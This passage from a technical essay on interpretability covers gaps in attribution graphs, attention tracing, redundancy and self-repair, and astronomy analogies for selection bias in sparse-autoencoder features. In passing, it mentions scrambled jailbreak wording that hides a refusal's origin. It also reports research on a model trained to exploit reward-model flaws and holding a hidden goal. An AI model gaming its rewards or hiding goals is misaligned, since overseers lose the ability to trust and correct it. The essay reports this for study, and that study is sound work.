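An important word can look irrelevant because the graph can't show how it affects where the model directs its attention. In one case study, the model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" by supplying "DAG" after an "N" already in the prompt. "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model directed its attention.

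A graph that shows only active latents can also leave out part of a mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude to name the sport Michael Jordan plays. By default, latents for being unable to answer are active when the model starts to respond to a question. Latents for familiar people and known answers suppress them, which allows the model to answer "Basketball". The graph for this prompt omits the suppressed latents, even though their inactivity is part of the reason the model answers.

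The researchers found this mechanism by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", for whom the "can't answer" latents stayed active. The comparison method works well if someone can think of a suitable contrasting prompt. It is less useful for a suppressed behaviour that no one suspects, because the transcoder has tens of millions of inactive latents and there is no obvious way to choose among them.

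Even this account was incomplete. According to the graph, activating the latents for unknown names on the Jordan prompt should have made the model decline to answer, but it didn't. Other changes worked only when the researchers pushed latents far beyond their normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism, though they say such failed predictions were uncommon in their case studies.

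Unusual inputs hide mechanisms because the transcoder reconstructs them badly. The clearest case is the scrambled request for malware, where error nodes hid the origin of the refusal. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often use strange wording, so graphs may be least informative on some of the prompts that safety researchers most want to understand.

### Before and after the extension to attention

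In July 2025, four months after the original papers, the Anthropic team published a way to trace attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). The paper is close to a before-and-after test because it returns to prompts on which the first version of the method had failed.

An attention head gives each earlier token a score and attends most to the tokens with the highest scores. For a head at token $q$ looking back at token $k$, the score is

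$$s_{qk} = \mathbf{x}_q^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k$$

where $\mathbf{x}_q$ and $\mathbf{x}_k$ are the activations at the two tokens and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. If an SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of latent directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ with activities $z_i$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents:

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} z_i^{(q)}\,z_j^{(k)}\;\mathbf{d}_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{d}_j \;+\; \text{terms involving biases and reconstruction errors}$$

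Each term shows how much one latent at the current token and one at the earlier token together raise or lower the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so they know which heads' scores to explain.

The simplest example is induction, in which a model continues a pattern that has already appeared. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The first version of the graph showed only a link from the earlier "Sally" to the output. Such a graph could have a perfect replacement score and still not explain why the model copied that word rather than another.

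The new version showed two stages. First, some heads attend from "Sally" to the word before it, because latents for first names match latents for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to tokens with latents for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle latents from the scores of the most relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

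Researchers had understood the basic idea of induction for years from studies of very small models. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their first graphs for this prompt could be seen as a step backwards from older methods.

Multiple choice is a better test because the explanation was less obvious. When the first graph failed to explain why Claude chose option B in a question about the end of the Second World War, Ameisen and colleagues inspected the model by hand, found latents for correct answers and guessed that attention relied on them. The new method supported this guess. Some heads tend to attend to tokens with a "correct answer" latent in general, and do so more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues weakened these latents on option B and strengthened them on A or C, and the results supported this mechanism.

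Although the extension had removed one blind spot, they still couldn't fully explain how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The "correct answer" latents seemed to depend on latents for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes obscured the connections between tokens.

Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they clash. Replacing a yellow latent with a red one in these heads' inputs changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The latents that fed into the answer were fairly similar for both questions, and the main difference was which heads carried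 the information. The first version of the graphs added all heads together, so it would have hidden that difference.

These are individual cases that the team had reason to revisit, so they don't provide a new success rate. The method also explains a head's score for one token at a time, but how much the head attends to a token depends on the other tokens' scores too. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowers the scores of the others, and the researchers have to look for such effects by hand.

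### When the prompt decides what a head appears to do

Explaining a head's behaviour on one prompt can still mislead us about its function. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) returned to a head from the multiple-choice mechanism and looked at the ordinary text where it was most active. None of the top examples were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to copy content that the model has marked as relevant, such as a correct option, the label for a review's sentiment, or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single general behaviour, but say they have examined too few examples to be sure.

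In other cases, a narrow task reveals only one of a component's several functions. Researchers had studied one attention head for its role in measuring line length, but it also connects the two halves of split words and the two tokens that make up a year. The explanation based on latents seemed to apply to every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested each one, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from the attention patterns or the latents.

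A third head shows how a clear result on designed prompts can overstate what researchers understand. Researchers tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text, where some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places and others involved only places from the same region.

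Such mixed functions appear to be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to study every attention head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. Researchers who find a circuit with one kind of prompt may therefore describe the mechanism correctly but give its parts names that are much too narrow.

Some newer tools start with a feature the researcher has already chosen. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) compares cases where a feature is present with cases where it is absent to find the directions an attention head uses for that feature. This method doesn't rely on an SAE's list of latents, but the researcher has to think of the feature first.

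### When circuits consisted of attention heads

Before transcoders, most published circuits in language models consisted of attention heads, and MLPs played a small part or none. An attention pattern shows which tokens a head reads from, so researchers could often guess what the head was doing from the pattern. MLP neurons were much harder to interpret. Some early studies avoided the problem by using small models without MLPs.

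The most influential circuit of this period is the one GPT-2 Small uses to identify an indirect object. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, some stop the model from attending to "John", and some copy the remaining name.

In 2022, and again in the first attribution-graph papers, researchers mostly published mechanisms made of the parts their tools could describe. A reader might therefore conclude from the 2022 literature that language models compute mainly with attention, and from the first attribution-graph papers that they compute mainly with MLPs, although the models had not changed in this way.

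The tasks also changed, which explains some of the difference. Choosing between two names in a sentence depends on moving information between tokens, whereas recalling a fact or adding two numbers relies more on transforming it. But researchers choose tasks partly to suit the available tools, so the effect of the task is hard to separate from the effect of the tool.

A fairer comparison applies two tools to the same task in the same model. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Their study was an exception to the focus on attention because it identified individual MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, later repeated the analysis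 with a cross-layer transcoder of about 590,000 latents.

The transcoder also had latents related to larger numbers, but they differed from the neurons. The latent with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted large numbers with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it would promote 62 even if the war had started in 1790. Another affected the output only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. Goodfire was surprised to also find latents for whether a number was odd or even. Anyone who saw only the neurons would say the model compares two years, while the latents suggest it uses a collection of narrower rules.

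Both descriptions could be correct, since many narrow rules can add up to a general comparison. Besides using different tools, the studies also selected components differently. Hanna and colleagues chose neurons using results from many prompts, while Goodfire chose latents from the graph for 1711 and then selected the clearest or most interesting ones by hand. Goodfire's search was therefore more likely to find latents that work only for years near 1711. Comparing the two studies shows that the method as a whole affects how a mechanism is described, but it doesn't show how much of that effect comes from the transcoder.

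### Redundancy and self-repair

To test whether a component belongs to a circuit, researchers often ablate it, which means replacing its output with zero or an average value and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. This can miss components that have substitutes. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply the correct answer on its own. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both would destroy the behaviour. Someone testing one head at a time would conclude that neither matters.

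Networks can also compensate for damage, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small that took over copying the name after they removed the heads that normally did it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues had to alter about 3% to 10% of the attention heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally". They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a later head starts doing so. When they held all the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads.

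Self-repair can change which components look important. Suppose one head adds 2 units to the model's preference for the right answer, but later heads compensate for 70% of the loss when it is ablated. Its measured effect is then 0.6. Another head adds 1.2 units and has no backup, so its measured effect is 1.2. If researchers keep only components with an effect of at least 1, they will include the weaker head and leave out the stronger one.

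This biases circuit tracing against mechanisms that have backups. The bias would be especially serious if networks tend to duplicate their most important mechanisms, which is plausible but far from established.

Attribution graphs handle some of these cases better than ablation because they measure what each part contributes when the model runs normally. Two parallel routes to the same answer can both appear in a graph, even if either alone would be enough. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes on almost every prompt they studied, including the direct and indirect routes from Dallas to Austin. But a backup head that is idle until another head fails normally contributes nothing, so it doesn't appear in the graph.

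The experiments used to confirm these graphs have a related weakness. When Ameisen and colleagues altered latents to test a graph, they kept attention patterns fixed at their values from the unaltered run. This makes the effects easier to interpret because other heads can't compensate by attending elsewhere, but it also excludes any effect the latents would have had by changing attention patterns. Omitting such effects is also one of the graphs' main limitations, so the tests can't reveal mechanisms that the graphs miss for this reason.

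### Is the field searching where the light is good?

The charge that researchers study what their tools make visible predates attribution graphs. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, a post published shortly before attribution graphs appeared, argued that the circuit for indirect objects was still the most interesting one in any language model. It added that if the methods worked well, people should already have mapped many interesting circuits in open models with 7 billion parameters.

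The post also criticises the field's priorities. Its author wants to know things such as what a model's goals and beliefs are, and thinks interpretability researchers too often start with a method and try to show that it works. The author's own attempt to find refusal circuits in a small Gemma model turned up little of interest. *Representation biases* makes a more specific version of the criticism when it warns about the streetlight effect, because it gives a reason to expect tools to favour some features over others.

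Attribution graphs address part of the complaint about results. A few months after the post, Lindsey and colleagues published mechanisms for planning, multi-step recall and refusal in a commercial model. They also studied a version of the model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. A latent for these flaws was active in all 100 chat-formatted prompts they tried, but in only one when they removed the chat formatting. This is much closer to a question about a model's goals. But the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, so the case doesn't show that they would have discovered it without that knowledge.

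The usual reply to the streetlight criticism is that sciences begin with the cases they can study. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope and note that in biology, descriptive work came before good theories. They also argue that pushing a limited tool as far as possible makes its limits clearer. The extension to attention supports their argument, because the team had published specific examples of the problem and solved part of it within four months.

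Some of the results also contradicted what the researchers expected, so the tool does not only confirm existing beliefs. In the study of poems, they expected the model to improvise its rhymes but found that it planned them. They also expected the model with the hidden goal to represent that goal only when it was relevant, but it did so at other times too.

Starting with tractable cases causes fewer problems if researchers later move on to harder ones, but so far they have done so unevenly. Kamath and colleagues explained attention on short prompts much like those in the original papers, and others have used the method in a similarly narrow range. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, for example, describes a way to automate graph interpretation, but its evidence comes only from short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B. Long prompts and long chains of reasoning are harder to trace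 because errors accumulate with each step and people struggle to read the larger graphs.

How much the selection matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. One well-tested example is enough to establish that Claude can plan a rhyme, however researchers chose it, but not how often language models plan or what share of their mechanisms are as orderly as the published ones. The selection matters even more when researchers search for a dangerous mechanism and find nothing. Lindsey and colleagues say that this should only slightly reduce concern about a model, because there is a significant chance their method would have missed the mechanism.

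## What does a detection limit do to a sample?

Astronomers have dealt with incomplete samples for over a century, because every telescope misses objects below a certain brightness. They can often calculate how this limit distorts a catalogue, and similar calculations suggest how an SAE might distort a list of features.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah compared SAEs to a telescope that at first shows only the brightest stars, which stand for the most common and important features. Olah noted that an SAE had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections. This suggested that the model had at least 100 times as many features as the SAE had found, most of them much rarer.

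The formula for how much a latent reduces the SAE's loss makes Olah's informal comparison more exact. For a strong feature, the reduction is roughly $p\,m^2$, where $p$ is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is active and $m$ is its strength. A star's apparent brightness is proportional to its luminosity, or total light output, divided by the square of its distance. A rare feature therefore has to be unusually strong to be detectable, just as a distant star has to be unusually luminous.

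| In a sky survey | In a list of SAE latents |
|---|---|
| Star | Feature |
| Luminosity | Strength when active, $m$ |
| Distance | Rarity, $1/p$ |
| Apparent brightness | Saving in loss, roughly $p\,m^2$ |
| Faintest detectable brightness | Smallest saving that earns a latent |
| Measurement error | Interference between features, choice of prompts |

The analogy between stars and features is imperfect. Stars are separate objects, but an SAE can split one feature into several latents or absorb it into others. Nearby stars also have about the same range of luminosities as slightly more distant ones, while a network may represent rare features more or less strongly than common ones. The astronomy therefore suggests predictions to test on language models, and most of the claims about features below are inferences from it.

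### Truncated and censored samples

*Statistical Methods for Astronomy* (Feigelson and Babu, 2012) explains that a detection limit can affect a sample in two ways. An astronomer who scans a patch of sky and records whatever is bright enough gets a truncated sample. The catalogue contains no information about the fainter objects, not even their number.

An astronomer who measures a new property of known objects gets a censored sample if some of them are too faint to detect. Suppose a radio telescope observes 100 known galaxies and detects 40. The other 60 stay in the sample, each with an upper limit on its radio brightness, so the astronomer knows that most of the galaxies are faint at radio wavelengths. If the same telescope had found 40 galaxies by scanning the sky, the sample would be truncated, and the astronomer would not know whether the full population was 50 or 50 million. Statisticians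 have well-established methods for censored samples, but Feigelson and Babu note that truncated ones are harder to analyse because less is known about the full population.

A list of SAE latents is a truncated sample of the model's features, because it leaves out any the SAE failed to detect. The reconstruction error puts an upper bound on the total contribution of the missing features, but not on their number. In the same way, astronomers can measure the combined light of stars they can't resolve individually without knowing how many there are.

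The study of concept coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet was closer to a censored sample. Templeton and colleagues started from lists of concepts, such as London's boroughs, so they could count those without a latent. If the model has a feature for a borough that lacks a latent, the missing latent suggests an upper limit on that feature's $p\,m^2$. A list of concepts differs from an astronomer's list of known galaxies, though, because the model may have no separate feature for some of the concepts.

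### Malmquist bias

A brightness limit also makes the average star in a catalogue more luminous than the average star in space, which astronomers call Malmquist bias. Luminous stars are visible from further away, so a survey collects them from a larger volume.

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which lower numbers are brighter and 5 magnitudes correspond to a factor of 100. A star's apparent magnitude $A$ is how bright it looks from Earth. Its absolute magnitude $M$ is how bright it would look from a distance of 10 parsecs, about 33 light years, and so measures its luminosity. For a star at a distance of $r$ parsecs,

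$$A - M = 5\log_{10}\left(\frac{r}{10}\right)$$

Suppose stars of one type are spread evenly through space, and their absolute magnitudes follow a normal distribution with mean $M_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Among the stars with a given apparent magnitude $A$, those with absolute magnitude $M$ all lie at the same distance, which is proportional to $10^{0.2(A-M)}$.

The number of stars in a thin shell at distance $r$ is proportional to $r^2$ times the shell's thickness. A small step in magnitude corresponds to a fixed percentage step in distance, so the thickness is proportional to $r$ and the number of stars to $r^3$, or $10^{0.6(A-M)}$. Multiplying this by the normal distribution gives the relative number of stars with each absolute magnitude:

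$$N(M) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(M-M_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\,10^{0.6(A-M)}$$

Writing $10^{-0.6M}$ as $e^{-bM}$, with $b = 0.6\ln 10 \approx 1.38$, and completing the square gives

$$N(M) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\left(M-(M_0-b\sigma^2)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is another normal distribution with the same spread but a different mean:

$$\langle M\rangle = M_0 - 0.6\ln(10)\,\sigma^2 \approx M_0 - 1.38\,\sigma^2$$

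If $\sigma = 0.5$, the stars are on average 0.35 magnitudes brighter than their type as a whole, or about 37% more luminous. This bias does not depend on the apparent magnitude $A$, so a more sensitive telescope would find more stars, but their average luminosity would still be too high by the same proportion.

The result doesn't hold for every arrangement of stars. *Eddington-Malmquist bias in a cosmological context* (Teerikorpi, 2015) gives the general formula, in which the bias depends on how quickly the number of stars grows towards fainter apparent magnitudes. If the density of stars fell in proportion to the inverse cube of distance, the larger volume at greater distances would contain no extra stars and the bias would vanish.

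Arthur Eddington derived the result for evenly spread stars in 1914, six years before Gunnar Malmquist published the general formula. Eddington wanted to know whether the division of stars into giants and dwarfs was real. Astronomers had mostly measured distances for stars that were either bright or nearby, and this selection might have created two groups out of one. For one class of stars, the gap between the groups was 11 magnitudes. Selection could have produced that gap only if $\sigma$ were almost 3 magnitudes, but the measured value averaged 1.14 across all classes. Eddington concluded that selection could not explain the division.

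A similar question arises with the James Webb Space Telescope, which has found early black holes that seem too massive for their galaxies. According to a study described in Universe Today, individual detections tend to pick out the most extreme cases. To reduce this bias, the researchers combined the light of many faint galaxies, about 2,000 in total.

The calculation for stars also applies to features if their frequencies follow Zipf's law. The number of features with a frequency above $p$ is then proportional to $1/p$. If an SAE learns exactly the features whose $p\,m^2$ is at least $c$, it finds a feature of strength $m$ when the feature's frequency is at least $c/m^2$, so the number it finds at that strength is proportional to $m^2/c$. If strength is also independent of frequency and $\ln m$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, completing the square again shows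 that the mean of $\ln m$ is $2\tau^2$ higher among the found features than among all features.

With $\tau = 0.5$, a typical found feature is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as strong as a typical feature. The limit $c$ affects how many features the SAE finds but not how unrepresentative their strengths are. A wider dictionary would therefore not reduce the bias until rarer features began to run out. The true $\tau$ could be larger or smaller, and a strong relation between frequency and strength would change the result. An L1 penalty also makes each latent's activity too low, which could partly hide the bias in measured strengths.

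The average strength of an SAE's latents is therefore probably a poor estimate of the average strength of a model's features.

### Eddington bias

Malmquist bias comes from real differences in luminosity, so it occurs even with perfect measurements, whereas Eddington bias comes from measurement error. Suppose 1,000 galaxies are slightly too faint for a survey and 100 are slightly brighter than the limit. If noise moves 10% of each group across the limit, 100 faint galaxies enter the catalogue and 10 bright ones drop out. The catalogue then has 190 galaxies, 100 of which are too faint to belong there and are recorded as brighter than they are.

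In Hogg and Turner, in *A maximum-likelihood method to improve faint source flux and color estimates*, the correction for an individual object depends on two quantities. One is the signal-to-noise ratio $R$, the measured brightness divided by its uncertainty. The other is $q$, which describes how quickly objects become more numerous as brightness falls: the number brighter than $S$ is proportional to $S^{-q}$. The most likely true brightness is then

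$$S_{\text{true}} = S_{\text{measured}}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{1-\frac{4(q+1)}{R^2}}\right)$$

For evenly spread objects, $q = 1.5$. The most likely true brightness is then about 3% below the measured one at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, and 11% below it at a ratio of 5. At a ratio of 3, the formula has no solution, because the measurement is too weak to outweigh the many fainter objects that noise could have made look this bright.

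Hogg and Turner tested the correction on very deep images from the Hubble Space Telescope. They made the background ten times noisier, picked out objects in the degraded images, and measured the same spots in the originals. The correction worked well down to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3. But below a ratio of 4, a significant number of the supposed objects had no light in the originals, and Hogg and Turner call detections at a ratio of 4 or less "practically useless".

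Teerikorpi (2004), in *Influence of a generalized Eddington bias on galaxy counts*, explains that Eddington bias affects counts at every magnitude, not just near the detection limit, if the counts rise more and more steeply towards fainter magnitudes. For evenly spread galaxies, errors of 0.5 magnitudes raise the count at each magnitude by about a quarter. If the counts rose in a straight line, errors would move as many galaxies into each magnitude range as out of it.

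### Selection by measured effect

Interpretability has its own sources of measurement error. Researchers measure a latent's effect on a limited number of prompts, and another set would give a slightly different result. Features also interfere with one another, so a latent may respond weakly when its feature is absent. For a rare feature, this can produce more false activations than real ones. If a feature is present on one token in 10,000, and interference activates its latent on one in 1,000 of the other tokens, about 10 of every 11 activations are false, even if the latent activates every time the feature is present. Looking only at the strongest activations avoids most false activations but excludes real cases where the feature is weak.

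Selecting latents for their large effects creates a version of the same bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on the design of experiments, describes it as the tendency to overestimate effects chosen for their size. Suppose the true effects of many latents on some behaviour are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the measurement error has the same spread. The true effect is then half the measured one on average, so a latent selected for a measured effect of 3 should have an effect of about 1.5 on fresh prompts.

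Researchers should therefore expect the largest reported effects to shrink when remeasured on new data. They can test this by choosing latents on one set of prompts and measuring their effects on another. This kind of luck may explain why adding SAE classifiers slightly lowered Kantamneni and colleagues' average final score, even though those classifiers had scored best in validation on some tasks.

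The larger the dictionary, the more latents pass a test by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the example of a researcher searching 32,000 latents for ones related to sentiment. Even if none were related, about 1,600 would pass at the common 5% significance level. The paper controls the share of false discoveries by comparing latents with knockoffs, which are artificial variables that imitate the latents' statistics but carry no extra information about the task. By this test, only about 25% of the highly active latents in one layer carried information relevant to the task.

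The result suggests that high activity is weak evidence that a latent matters for a particular behaviour. Some of the other 75% may represent something real that is unrelated to the task, and a strict test will also reject some relevant latents.

Small changes in the input can also change which latents are active. In a TopK SAE, a latent just above the cutoff can drop out when its score changes slightly. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with paraphrases, which keep a text's meaning but change its wording. In one SAE for GPT-2, 94.1% of the active latents nearest the cutoff were inactive after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

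Rarer latents were more often close to the cutoff. Among latents active on 0.5–5% of examples, the share that stayed active after paraphrasing fell from 64.5% at $K = 32$ to 49.7% at $K = 128$, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference. The most common latents were much more stable.

A paraphrase works somewhat like a second photograph of the same patch of sky, though Huang and colleagues don't describe this as Eddington bias. Many latents that only just made the first list were missing from the second. Some may have dropped out for good reason, because a paraphrase can remove a specific word that a latent represents. The experiment also followed only latents that were active on the original text. To measure the bias, researchers would also need to count the latents that became active after paraphrasing and have an independent way to tell which activations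 were correct.

### Correlations created by the limit

A detection limit can also make two unrelated properties look related. In a survey limited by apparent brightness, the minimum detectable luminosity grows with the square of the distance. Less luminous galaxies therefore drop out of the sample as distance increases, so distant galaxies look more luminous on average even if they are no different from nearby ones.

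*Studying distant galaxies* (2017) gives an example based on redshift, the stretching of light that astronomers use to measure distance. Galaxies fainter than absolute magnitude −20 make up most of the sample at a redshift of 0.05, but the survey detects none that faint at a redshift of 0.2. Light from distant galaxies left them longer ago, so anyone comparing the two groups without allowing for the detection limit would conclude that galaxies used to be much more luminous.

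The same thing can happen with features. Suppose features have a frequency of 0.01, 0.0001 or 0.000001 and a strength of 1, 10 or 100. All nine combinations are equally common, so strength and frequency are independent. If an SAE finds only features with a $p\,m^2$ of at least 0.01, six of the nine combinations remain:

| Frequency $p$ | Strengths in the network | Strengths found | Average strength found |
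|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1, 10, 100 | 1, 10, 100 | 37 |
| 0.0001 | 1, 10, 100 | 10, 100 | 55 |
| 0.000001 | 1, 10, 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the network, the average strength is 37 at every frequency. Among the features found, the rarest are almost three times as strong as the most common, and the correlation between the logarithms of strength and frequency is −0.5 instead of 0.

In this example, the SAE found all the rare features with a strength of 100, so the rare features it missed are the weaker ones. A researcher who sees only the found features might conclude that the network represents rare features especially strongly, perhaps to compensate for their rarity, and might then expect the missed ones to be strong too.

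A detection limit can also create a correlation between two properties that both affect detection. In *Luminosity-Luminosity Correlations in Flux-Limited Multiwavelength Data*, Singal, Petrosian and colleagues (2018) simulated quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies. The simulated quasars' optical and radio luminosities were unrelated, but they were strongly correlated among the quasars that passed a brightness limit for each kind of light. Distant quasars passed only if they were luminous in both, while most of the nearby ones that passed were less luminous in both.

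The simulated quasars' luminosities also changed over cosmic time, which can add to the correlation, but Singal and colleagues showed mathematically that brightness limits alone can produce one. They cite earlier work that attributed most, but not all, of the observed correlation between real quasars' optical and radio luminosities to selection.

This matters for judging whether strong features tend to be important. Suppose half of all features are strong, half are influential, and the two properties are unrelated, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of features. Suppose also that there are ten rare features for every common one. Researchers report every common feature, but a rare one only if it is strong enough for the SAE to detect and influential enough to attract attention.

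For every four common features they report, one for each combination of strong or weak and influential or not, they also report ten rare features that are both strong and influential. Of these 14 features, 12 are strong, and 11 of those are influential, compared with one of the two weak features. Strength therefore seems to predict influence very well, although it doesn't predict it at all in the network.

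Researchers who use reported features to show that the easily detected ones matter most therefore need to check for this effect. The relationship may still be true. Fel and colleagues measured the importance of all 10,000 features in their dictionary, so they avoided the second kind of selection in this example, but not the first.

A limit can also hide a real correlation by leaving only a narrow range of values. Gamma-ray bursts are brief, extremely powerful explosions that can leave an X-ray afterglow. *The intrinsic luminosity-decay correlation in subsamples of GRB X-ray afterglows* (2026) examines the relationship between the afterglow's luminosity and how fast it fades. The correlation was less robust in the most distant group, which contained mainly luminous bursts. The paper gives Malmquist bias as the likely cause but doesn't rule out a physical change in the bursts over time. Likewise,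 if an SAE finds only strong features, the correlation between strength and importance could be weaker among them than across all features.

Some detection limits do not bias a regression, which estimates how one variable depends on others. *Coping with Selection Effects* (Mantz, 2019) explains how truncation affects regression and notes special cases where researchers can ignore it. A well-known case is selection that depends only on the explanatory variables. Suppose an SAE selects features by frequency and strength alone. At any given frequency and strength, the features it finds then have the same average importance as the ones it misses. Researchers could therefore estimate how importance depends on both, at least for combinations that the SAE sometimes finds. The estimate would become biased if they also selected features for their large effects.

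A sample is usually subject to several detection limits. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) points out that many sky surveys choose their targets from an earlier catalogue, so they are subject to that catalogue's limits as well as their own. Published attribution graphs likewise combine the limits of the transcoder, the pruning and the researchers' choice of cases. Any of these steps could produce a trend across published circuits. To rule them out, researchers need to know how often each step keeps each kind of mechanism.

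## How can a tool's detection rate be measured?

Astronomers measure how much a survey misses by adding known signals to its data and counting how many the survey finds. This method, called injection and recovery, estimates completeness, the share of real objects of a given kind that the survey detects. (The completeness score of an attribution graph is a different quantity.) Astronomers also measure purity, the share of reported detections that are real, by searching data that contain no real signals. A tool that reports everything has perfect completeness but very poor purity, so neither figure is very informative alone.

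### Planted planets in the Kepler survey

NASA's Kepler space telescope monitored about 200,000 stars between 2009 and 2013 for transits, the slight dimming caused by a planet passing in front of its star. An Earth-sized planet dims a Sun-like star by less than 0.01%, so Kepler's software had to combine several transits. It required at least three, with a combined signal at least 7.1 times the noise. A second program, the Robovetter, then sorted the detections into planet candidates and false positives.

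If a planet crosses its star $N$ times and dims it by $d$ each time, the combined signal is roughly proportional to $d\sqrt{N}$. Its square, $N d^2$, has the same form as $p\,m^2$, the approximate saving that determines whether a feature gets a latent. In four years, a planet with a 10-day orbit crosses its star about 146 times, and one with a one-year orbit crosses about 4 times. If both planets dim their stars by the same amount, the combined signal from the 10-day planet is about six times as strong.

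Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, added simulated transits to the images of 146,295 stars, one planet per star, and ran the search software as usual. It recovered 45,281 of the planets, or 31%. This is not Kepler's completeness, because the researchers deliberately planted many planets that were too faint to detect, in order to see where detection starts to fail. A recovery rate averaged over all the planted signals depends on what the researchers chose to plant, so they broke it down by type of signal and star:

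| Planted signals | Share of strong signals recovered |
|---|---|
| Orbits up to about 300 days | 95–96% |
| Longest orbits | 87–91% |
| Stars with little correlated noise | 97% |
| Stars with a lot of correlated noise | 90% |
| Faintest stars | 81% |

Recovery was about as good on the few camera detectors that produce many false signals as on the others, although the team had expected those signals to hide real planets. Recovery rates also varied significantly between versions of the software, so a rate measured for one version can't be used to correct a catalogue made with another. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II* (Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues, 2015) had already shown that using assumed detection rates instead of measured ones biased estimates of how common planets are.

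The Robovetter rejects some real planets too. To measure how many, Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017) ran it on the planted planets that the search had found, in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*. It kept 85.2% of them overall. They also mapped this share by planet size and orbital period for Sun-like stars, and it was 74–88% for small planets with long orbits, which include the planets most like Earth. A planet has to pass both stages, so the rates multiply. If the search finds 90% of some type of planet and the Robovetter keeps 80% of those, the catalogue contains 72% of that type.

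### False alarms in inverted and scrambled data

To measure purity, Thompson and colleagues needed data with Kepler's noise but no planets. They made one set by turning the brightness measurements upside down, so that transits became brightenings, which the software ignores. They made another by rearranging the four years of data, so that a planet's transits no longer came at regular intervals. After they removed stars with known planets and other misleading signals, the search still produced 28,735 detections from the two sets, all presumably false, and the Robovetter rejected 99.6% of them.

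Even so, many of the catalogue's faint, long-period candidates are probably false. Let $E$ be the share of false alarms that the Robovetter rejects. If it rejects $N_{\text{rej}}$ signals and accepts $N_{\text{acc}}$, and nearly all the rejected ones are false alarms, there must have been about $N_{\text{rej}}/E$ false alarms in total. The purity is then

$$R = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{rej}}}{N_{\text{acc}}}\cdot\frac{1-E}{E}$$

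A filter that rejects almost all false alarms can still produce a mostly false list if real signals are rare enough. Suppose $E$, the share of false alarms that the Robovetter rejects, is 98.8%, and the Robovetter rejects 988 signals and accepts 20. There were then about 1,000 false alarms, and it accepted 12 of them, so only 8 of the 20 candidates are real. For weak signals with periods over 200 days, Thompson and colleagues measured an $E$ of about 98.8% and a purity of about 37%.

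The estimate also depends on how researchers remove the planets from the data. The estimated purity of these candidates was 24% with inverted data and 51% with scrambled data. Inversion preserves camera artefacts that recur once a year, while scrambling breaks most of them up. Inversion can't reproduce the sudden drops in brightness that follow a cosmic ray hit, because it turns them into jumps. Thompson and colleagues combined the two sets and suggested that the true purity lay between the two estimates.

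Raising purity usually lowers completeness. Keeping only the candidates that the Robovetter gave the highest confidence scores raised purity to 85% for weak signals with periods of 200 to 500 days, but reduced the share of planted planets that passed vetting to just over half.

### Models that play board games

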